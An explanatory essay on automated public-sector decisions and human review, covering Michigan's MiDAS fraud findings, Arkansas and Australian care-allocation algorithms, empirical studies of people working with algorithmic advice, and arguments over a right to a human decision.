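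By August 2015 the agency had issued 40,195 findings of fraud through MiDAS without any human involvement. It later reviewed them and concluded that about 85% were wrong. An earlier review of some 22,000 of the automated cases had put the error rate at 93%, the figure people usually quote. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 fraud findings over the same period, and the agency concluded that 44% of those were also wrong.

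This comparison is unusually informative because one agency enforced the same law with and without people during the same two years. The error rate was about twice as high when no person took part. Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, because cases were not assigned at random and the system may have settled different kinds of case by itself. Even with human review, the error rate was 44%. An official who starts from a computer's accusation and an unanswered questionnaire has little to work with. Still, MiDAS supports the case against unreviewed decisions better than Robodebt does, because someone has to judge intent, and nobody did so for some 40,000 accusations.

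Michigan's legislators chose the fourfold penalty, which would have ruined some people even if officials had reviewed every file carefully. But a severe penalty makes each false accusation more harmful, so a legislature that sets one has a stronger reason to require review.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people would receive each week. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system a nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but the software sorted the person into a category that determined the hours. One assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee, an example of what forms leave out. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes the case from a 2018 article by the journalist Colin Lecher.

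Lecher describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help getting out of bed and eating. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. The nurse could not tell her why. A lawsuit by recipients revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The version in use also did not properly account for diabetes.

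The two errors had different causes and point to different remedies. In the amputee's case, a person answered the question literally, and the algorithm processed the answer as designed. Better code would not have helped, but a nurse who could set the hours after seeing the result might have. The mistake about cerebral palsy was in the code, and no nurse could have found it by reading one file, because the software gave no reasons. But she could have noticed that a woman who plainly needed as much help as the year before was about to lose 24 hours a week. With authority to refuse that result, she could have protected the woman without knowing what caused the error, and a few such refusals might have led the state to check the software.

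The Arkansas case is good evidence that human review had caught absurd results, or could have. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the cuts in general, because a state that wants to spend less, or to keep some nurses from granting more hours than others, can set fixed hours without software, and some people will still lose care they need. The clearest harm from automation is the hours lost to the coding error, because no one had chosen to cut them.

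### Assessors who cannot change the result

Australia's aged care system, introduced two years after the Robodebt inquiry reported, kept human assessors but removed their authority. An assessor interviews older people who want help at home under the Support at Home programme and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns each person one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and another sets their priority in the queue. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

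According to internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate decides the level of funding but must use the methods that the rules prescribe. Those methods lead to one result, so the delegate has no choice about it. Although someone has met the older person and an official has formally made the decision, nobody has judged whether the outcome suits her.

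The department had earlier described the assessors' role differently. HelloCare (2025) reported that a May 2025 guide allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, and the tool had buttons for an *override*, in which a person replaces the system's result with a different decision. But officials later told a Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove this ability about a year before the guide, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. The change took effect on 1 November 2025. In The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asks what the point of the assessors is if they can't override the tool and it doesn't use their written observations.

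The department defends the tool as consistent, saying that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out more fairly. This repeats the earlier argument about noise, which has some force. But consistent results are only fair if they match people's needs reasonably well. The Hindustan Times article points out that there is no public evidence that anyone tested whether the scores predict the care people turn out to need. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with each pattern of answers would need. The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires, each with its own errors.

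Complaints soon followed. iTnews reported in July 2026 that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were given a lower level of support. A human assessor would want to know why. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* describes a family's complaint about their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. In June the government brought in new rules that gave priority to people with motor neurone disease. When a system has no discretion, officials have to learn of a type of case it handles badly and write a rule for it, so people with rarer conditions must wait until someone notices them too.

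Formal challenges rose steeply. The Aged Care Guide counted 989 requests for a review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Of the requests it had dealt with, the department confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those 224 decisions. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% can't be applied to all results, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. With more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, a few hundred successful challenges could reflect a fairly small error rate, or how few frail people go through with an appeal.

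The increase can't be attributed entirely to the loss of the override either. The new programme and a new Aged Care Act began on the same day, and more people might have challenged unfamiliar decisions even if assessors had kept the override.

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. His report appeared on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One was to give people affected by automated decisions plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to let the public see the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson is quoted in Orange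 City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* as saying that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not.

The Ombudsman's inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but he replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he thought it still unclear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce people's results. The case establishes that assessors who see a wrong result can't correct it, but the number of wrong results remains unknown.

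Automation only partly explains even the established problem. The law binds the delegate to the prescribed method, so an assessor using a calculator and a printed copy of the rules would have no more freedom than one using a tablet. The long waits also have other causes. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding, and that over 106,000 were waiting at the end of June 2026. An algorithm can put the wrong person at the front of the queue, but the queue's length depends on how much care the government pays for and how much providers can supply.

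The department has changed the tool so that assessors can reopen and amend an assessment, but they still can't overrule the result. Sector experts call this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The change will help if the assessor made a mistake in the answers. If the answers were right and the result is still absurd, she can only change the result by recording something she doesn't believe, which would also spoil the data the department needs to find faults in the algorithm.

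The other remedy is to let assessors override the system again. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to allow this, and Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported on 6 July 2026 that the Senate had voted for it. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews wrote about it that month. Assessors still had no legal authority to replace the system's results when the Ombudsman reported on 26 October, so the bill had apparently not become law. He recommended a similar change, for results that are clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's interests, but the department only noted his recommendation. HeadTopics reports that a Senate committee has also urged the government to let clinicians override the algorithms. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent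 review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. If older people have to apply for an exceptional-circumstances review themselves, they will have to show that a result is wrong after it has taken effect, whereas an assessor with an override could correct it before they received it.

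## Who decides better: the machine, the human or the two together?

Campaigners who want Australia's aged care assessors to get their override back assume that the assessors would use it well. The assessors would probably correct some absurd results but might also spoil some sound ones, and only evidence can show which would happen more often. An institution can leave a decision to a person, leave it to software, or let a person decide after seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers have compared these arrangements in courts, in recruitment and in experiments. On average, people decide better with the software's advice than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or software, does better alone. Some reviewers do improve on the software's decisions, and it is becoming clearer how they differ from those who don't.

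### Predicting who will come back to court

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so it is a convenient way to compare people with machines. In the best-known comparison, published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They used "crime" mainly to mean failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

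The researchers had to simulate because court records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes (the labels) exist only for the people an earlier decision-maker selected. Similarly, a lender learns only whether the people it lent to repay, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hired.

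Missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two men have identical records. The judge releases one because his employer has come to court to vouch for him, and jails the other, who has nobody. Neither fact is in the court's database. The first man returns for his trial, so the model learns that men with this record are safe to release, and it would release the second man too. The judge may have been right to jail him, but the data can't show whether he would have returned, because he was never released.

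Comparing a model with judges is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so both kinds should see similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss a court date. A strict judge releases 80 of every 100, and 14 miss one. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes they know, and let the model pick ten more people to jail. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the model's 80 releases did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80.

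A good result for one model is weak evidence about others. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, which the company keeps secret, yet it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. An agency has to test a product against its own staff to find out whether the product would do better.

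### Accurate about the wrong thing

Comparing human and machine decisions requires a measure of success, and a model can do very well on the wrong one. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the standard example in 2019. American hospitals were using an algorithm to find patients who would benefit from an extra-care programme. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were accurate. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting treatment. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

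A simple comparison of accuracy would have hidden the algorithm's fault, which was that it predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. A nurse who picked out the neediest patients would have predicted costs less accurately than the algorithm, and so would have been judged the worse decision-maker. Predictive optimisation is especially prone to predicting the wrong thing because it needs a target that somebody has already recorded, and hospitals record spending more reliably than need.

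Bail is a relatively easy case for comparing judges with algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, so the judge and the algorithm have the same task. Even there, the data record arrests rather than offences, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

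In hiring, people disagree about what counts as a correct decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider someone who oversees a hiring system under European law. The system's provider states how accurate it should be, but the overseer also has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, and it is unclear whether she must accept the provider's view of what is fair. If she rejects a recommendation that the provider would call correct, there may be no agreed answer to judge her decision against.

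### What people do with a machine's advice

Institutions that keep a person involved usually hope to combine the strengths of human and machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether this works in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Participants included doctors, students and online workers.

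The experiments measured performance differently, so the researchers converted the results into a common unit, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People did much better with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a claim, the loss was slightly larger, at −0.27. Judged only by these scores, it would have been better to find out whether the person or the AI performed better and let that one work alone.

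In more than 95% of these arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination did better than either one alone when people working alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the AI's help raised this to 69%, still below the AI's own score. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

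People can misuse a machine's advice in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an official might confirm a computer's fraud finding even though the payslips in the file explain the mismatch behind it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Better software may increase automation bias, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research by Dell'Acqua on what he calls "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was of higher quality.

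Automation bias is also hard to prove in a particular case. An official who agrees with the software may have deferred to it, or may have considered the file and judged the software to be right. To tell which, somebody has to know what she would have decided without the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof when people dispute the right answer.

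### A biased adviser

Deployers often present human review as a protection against discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who first added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

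About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians.

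Yet they did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because advice that people mostly disregard can still influence their choices when it always favours the same side. A reviewer who sees one pair at a time would also struggle to notice this influence, which shows up only across many decisions.

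Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever kind they had. This finding is less secure than the others because the team tested the models on the same 528 applicants the models had learned from, so the AI may have looked more accurate than it would be with new people. The stakes were also a few euros rather than a real job or loan.

In follow-up interviews about such choices, 13 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the project that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

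### Recruiters in Denmark

In the Danish study by Kaya and Bogers, people and software did better together than either did alone, at least by one measure. The study covered 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy the AI recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database herself, or ignore it. Jobindex hid the candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

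Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the proportion of available women whom recruiters contacted by the proportion of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men, and a lower ratio means they were less likely to contact women.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's to men's chances |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top candidates, if recruiters had contacted them all) | 0.699 |
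| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list, then searched | 0.854 |

The candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, while those they found afterwards through their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the AI's recommendations improved the later searches, perhaps because recruiters wanted a more diverse shortlist.

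Some of the advantage may also have come from the vacancies themselves. Recruiters chose which vacancies to handle with the AI's help, partly by how difficult they looked, so these vacancies may differ from the rest. The AI's own top candidates were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at its list (0.710) than for all vacancies together (0.699).

Another weakness of the measure is that it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database. A month with many vacancies for mechanics could lower the ratio even if recruiters treated equally qualified men and women alike. But when Kaya and Bogers looked within single occupations, men still had the advantage in 85% of them.

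Gender balance is also different from accuracy. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the employers hired, let alone how well those people did the job, so the study can't establish which arrangement found the best people. The study does show that the AI alone would have contacted a less balanced group than the recruiters did, even though the recruiters often started from its list.

### The arithmetic of review

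Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of the machine's correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Suppose that *e* is 5%, *c* is 30% and *o* is 2%. The machine gets 500 of every 10,000 cases wrong. The reviewer catches 150 of these errors and misses 350. She also wrongly overturns 190 of the 9,500 correct results. That leaves 540 wrong decisions, so the agency has paid for a review that raised the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

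Review breaks even when the errors she catches equal the errors she adds, or ec = (1 − e)o. In this example, *c* would have to be

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ 0.05 = 0.38.

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time. Even a reviewer who wrongly changes only one in fifty of its correct results would have to fix 38% of its errors just to leave the total number of errors unchanged, because correct results outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one.

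The better the machine, the harder it is for a reviewer to help. If she wrongly overrides 2% of its correct results, the share of its errors she must correct to break even rises with its accuracy as follows.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors she must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | impossible |

If a system gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who corrects all 100 errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions adds 198 new errors. By contrast, about 85% of the fraud findings that Michigan's MiDAS system made by itself were wrong, so almost any honest review of them would have helped.

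The formula also explains how the same AI could lead to such different results for birds and hotel reviews. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. With birds, people cut the error rate to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 17 ÷ 27, or 63%, of the AI's errors, even if they never overrode a correct answer. With hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31%, so they must have overridden at least 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%, of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors.

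Automation bias makes reviewers correct fewer of the machine's errors and also override fewer of its correct results. A reviewer who approves everything adds the cost of her salary without reducing the error rate. Algorithm aversion makes reviewers override more correct results. Telling them to be more sceptical will probably increase both corrections and mistaken overrides, which may or may not help. Reviewers need to get better at telling the machine's errors from its correct results.

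The formula weights all errors equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the 150 errors that the reviewer catches are refusals of people who qualify for a benefit, and the 190 she adds are payments to people who don't. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as an unjustified payment, her review reduces the total harm even though it increases the number of mistakes. An agency that reviews only refusals is implicitly judging that wrongful refusals are worse. The formula also counts every override of a wrong result as a correction. With eight funding levels, as in Australia's aged care system, a reviewer can spot a wrong result and replace it with another wrong one.

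### Oversight in name only

A rule that requires human review does not make *c* any higher. Ben Green's 2022 critique of oversight policies for government algorithms is based on this point. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. A legislature that worries an algorithm is flawed may permit it on condition that a person checks the results. If the reviewer can't catch the errors, they still reach the public, but the condition has made the algorithm look acceptable and allows the agency to avoid accountability for the harm. Green concludes that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms instead of protecting people from them.

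The evidence supports Green's premise in many cases, including Michigan, where 44% of the fraud findings were wrong even when staff took part. His conclusion depends on what agencies would do without a policy of human oversight. They might have to defend the algorithm on its merits, as Green would presumably want, or they might use it with no reviewer. The government ran Robodebt for years without a human check on individual debts to make it look respectable. Green's argument is strongest where a legislature would have refused to allow the system without human oversight.

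Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism from policies to language. They use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for descriptions that use a human presence to make a system look as good as possible. They also object to the metaphor of a loop itself. When an operator controls a robot remotely, information flows from sensors to her and her instructions flow back to the machine, which forms a loop. A system that decides on loans has no such return path. People also talk about keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they only mean keeping her informed. A deployer can exploit this ambiguity, since a supervisor who receives a weekly report is in the loop in the colloquial sense but can't change a decision.

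As a remedy, they propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence for it. This goes further than Baum and Laux's causal test, which requires only that the person be able to block or change a decision. An official who can veto every refusal passes the causal test even if her vetoes do no good.

Wilson and colleagues overstate their case when they infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI is better than people, people using it do worse than the AI alone. But in those same cases, the AI's help also brought larger gains over people working alone (*g* = 0.74). A better model makes the reviewer less useful, but it doesn't necessarily make the final decisions worse.

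In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. They count a human as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases. A system may seem to involve human judgement when it doesn't, which they call "skeuomorphic humanity" after the design term for imitating an older object's appearance. A system may also seem automatic when people are doing the work out of sight, which they call "faux automation". Their example is a robot that looks self-directed but has a remote driver.

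Australia's aged care delegate comes close to skeuomorphic humanity, because the delegate formally decides but has no choice about the result. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a false appearance deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest decisions, and an older person cannot change the result by persuading the delegate. They also argue that it hampers public debate about what to automate. Faux automation makes the evidence misleading too, because anyone who judged such a product by its results would credit the software with work that people did.

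Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives two practical reasons why human review often becomes a formality. Reviewers can't keep up with software, and an organisation that employed enough of them to consider each case properly would no longer need the software. Reviewers also have little power over the system they review. His example is content moderation on social networks, where software decides which posts reach a moderator and which it removes at once, so moderators can't correct mistakes that never reach them. If a fifth of the software's errors reach moderators and they catch half of those, *c* is 10%.

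Clyde's dilemma about numbers is too stark, because an organisation can concentrate its reviewers on the doubtful cases. This depends on whether the software can recognise those cases, which experiments on abstention can test. His point about power is harder to answer, because the organisation that pays the reviewers also sets their quotas and instructions.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

The best evidence that some reviewers add value also suggests that such reviewers may be unusual. Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a bail algorithm. The algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judges often override it. For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had decided and had released the same proportion of defendants. Matching the release rate keeps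 the comparison fair to lenient judges, who see more misconduct simply because they release more people. The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by extrapolating from judges with different release rates, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than flipping a coin. But the remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

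The successful judges would be hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, while the less successful judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they were more likely to jail other defendants who posed little risk.

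This is a working paper, and its explanation of why some judges do better is tentative. Still, its findings indicate that a human check helps in some cases but not in others. Angelova and colleagues infer that no single oversight policy will suit every group of decision-makers. The most skilled might keep their discretion while the others follow the algorithm's recommendations more strictly.

### What a useful reviewer needs

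A human reviewer's most important advantage is information that the software lacks. A reviewer who sees only the data that the software has already processed has to be better at combining it, which is usually the software's strength. In Arkansas, the nurse who visited Tammy Dobbs could see how much help she needed, whereas the software had only the answers on a form. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient. Extra information does not guarantee better decisions, however, since the less successful judges also had it and made worse ones.

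It may also matter whether the reviewer judges a case before seeing the machine's answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that a person and an AI together reliably outperform either alone when they judge separately and a formula combines their answers. The person can't copy the machine because she hasn't seen its answer. But she also doesn't make the final decision, so an agency using this method would need another way to deal with absurd results.

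A reviewer also needs time to use what she knows. An official who has to approve four hundred cases a day can't phone a claimant or wait for a payslip that could settle the matter. The evidence that extra time improves decisions is weaker. In the Danish study, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced than those whose summaries they had only seen. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, but their data can't separate scrutiny from the other reasons for contacting someone.

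A reviewer needs the authority to change the result, since without it *c* is zero. But formal authority may not be enough. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines, so reviewers might not use an override that their managers discourage.

Feedback lets a reviewer learn when to trust the machine. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. The typical participant worked through 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Human and machine together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

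The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its recommendations. With feedback, *g* was 0.30, though still uncertain, and without feedback it was −0.31. An explanation may make a recommendation more persuasive even when it is wrong, and people can learn to tell good recommendations from bad ones only if they later find out which were right. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, and those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle whether feedback caused the difference.

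Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory, partly because of selective labels, meaning that whether a decision was right is discovered only for some cases. If an official overrides a refusal and pays the claimant, the agency may later discover that the claimant didn't qualify. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, she will probably hear nothing unless the claimant appeals. She therefore learns about wrong payments but seldom about wrong refusals, and may become stricter than the facts warrant. An agency could correct this by fully investigating a random sample of refusals and telling the reviewers what it found. This would also let it estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

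## Is there a right to a human decision?

Suppose an agency's software makes fewer mistakes than any reviewer the agency could hire. A claimant whom the software refuses might still object that a person should have decided her case. European data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone, but a legal right can lack a good moral basis. The moral debate is about whether anything justifies such a right, and whether the justification still holds when software decides better than people do.

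### Huq's four grounds

Huq examines four possible grounds for the right, mostly with welfare and criminal justice in mind, and finds each of them insufficient.

Huq disputes both assumptions behind the simplest argument for a right to a human decision: that everyone is entitled to an accurate decision, and that people decide more accurately than machines. The US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct verdict, even for prisoners facing execution. The law instead requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases, and the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" allows for some innocent people being convicted. Machines also often make fewer mistakes than people at the tasks they can do. Huq cites a study of defendants accused of domestic violence, which estimated that letting a model decide whom to release would cut the proportion who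 reoffended from 20% to 10%. Accuracy is therefore a reason to prefer human decisions only where people are more accurate.

The second ground is the decision subject's interest in taking part. She may value a hearing even if it makes no difference to the result. Huq infers from American criminal procedure that the law protects the choice of a representative more than participation for its own sake. Most defendants choose a lawyer, who speaks for them, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that they probably don't understand. But a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still takes part, because somebody has to listen to her side.

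Taking part can also change the outcome. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show why everyone needs access to a human. Huq replies that a right of review would also be open to the "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people whom the machine had refused correctly.

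Some invented numbers illustrate his worry. A machine refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused appeal, and the reviewer reverses 40 of those 50 refusals. A fifth of the other 900 appeal, and the reviewer reverses 45 of those 180. The reviewer has corrected 40 errors and made 45 new ones. She has also helped only people who appealed, and Huq expects wealth and social class to influence who appeals. He points to American sentencing as a warning. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

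Huq would therefore rather spend money on repairing the system for everyone. He thinks the morally important question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and that a mistake in her case doesn't by itself prove she was wronged.

This seems right about the initial refusal but wrong about what comes after. Even a good procedure makes some mistakes, and an agency may not be at fault for one it couldn't have noticed. But if the agency still refuses Taylor after she has shown that its information is wrong, it is knowingly refusing a woman who qualifies. Criminal courts accept that some convictions will be mistaken, and they still hear appeals. Taylor therefore has a claim to correction, however low the overall error rate. This doesn't yet give her a claim to a human decision, because software that could check her evidence and amend the record would also be enough.

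The third ground Huq considers is that the state should act against people only for good reasons, and only on evidence about them as individuals. The demand for reasons needs a longer discussion. To the demand for individual evidence, Huq replies that even good judgement often relies on generalisations. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations because of statistics about whole populations, so he sees no obvious objection to using statistics to predict what one person will do. A machine can also take in evidence about an individual, which an official may ignore.

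He accepts that statistics are a worse basis for blame, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain why. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, has good reason to believe the screen is blue now. So does a friend who walks past and sees it, but her belief depends on the screen's actual colour. The owner would have believed it was blue whatever it showed. Similarly, a court that convicts a man because nine in ten people like him are guilty would have convicted him even if he had obeyed the law, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to obey it.

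Huq thinks this does little to support the case for human decisions, because governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and because deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. The second reason is doubtful. An honest man convicted because of what similar people do has his own complaint, since nothing he did could have prevented the conviction. Michigan's unemployment agency did something similar when it treated averaged wages and an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. But this complaint is about the type of evidence, so it applies equally to an official who uses the same averages.

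The last ground for a right to a human decision is harm to society as a whole. Automation makes it cheap for a government to interfere in people's lives, as it did in the Robodebt scheme. It may also give more power to organisations that already have a great deal, or stop the law from developing through judges' decisions in new kinds of case. Huq shares some of these concerns but doubts that an individual right would help much, because people who decide separately whether to insist on a human can't do much about a powerful institution. Robodebt supports his view, since a rule requiring staff to investigate every debt would have protected far more people than a right that each recipient had to know about and use.

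### The better-decision argument

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a model calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly to require, at a minimum, that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the common standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details for later work.

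The industry standard is a weak part of this proposal, since an industry's common practice may be poor. A person affected by a decision would also find the right hard to use, because she can learn almost nothing from one refusal about how well the system works. Somebody with access to many decisions would have to enforce the right for her.

Huq does not think that machines should decide everything. He considers them unsuited to questions with an ethical component, and they also need enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict. Critics of tools that predict violence say, for example, that nobody has a good measure of a person's propensity to violence. If the critics are right, no amount of calibration would make such a tool acceptable.

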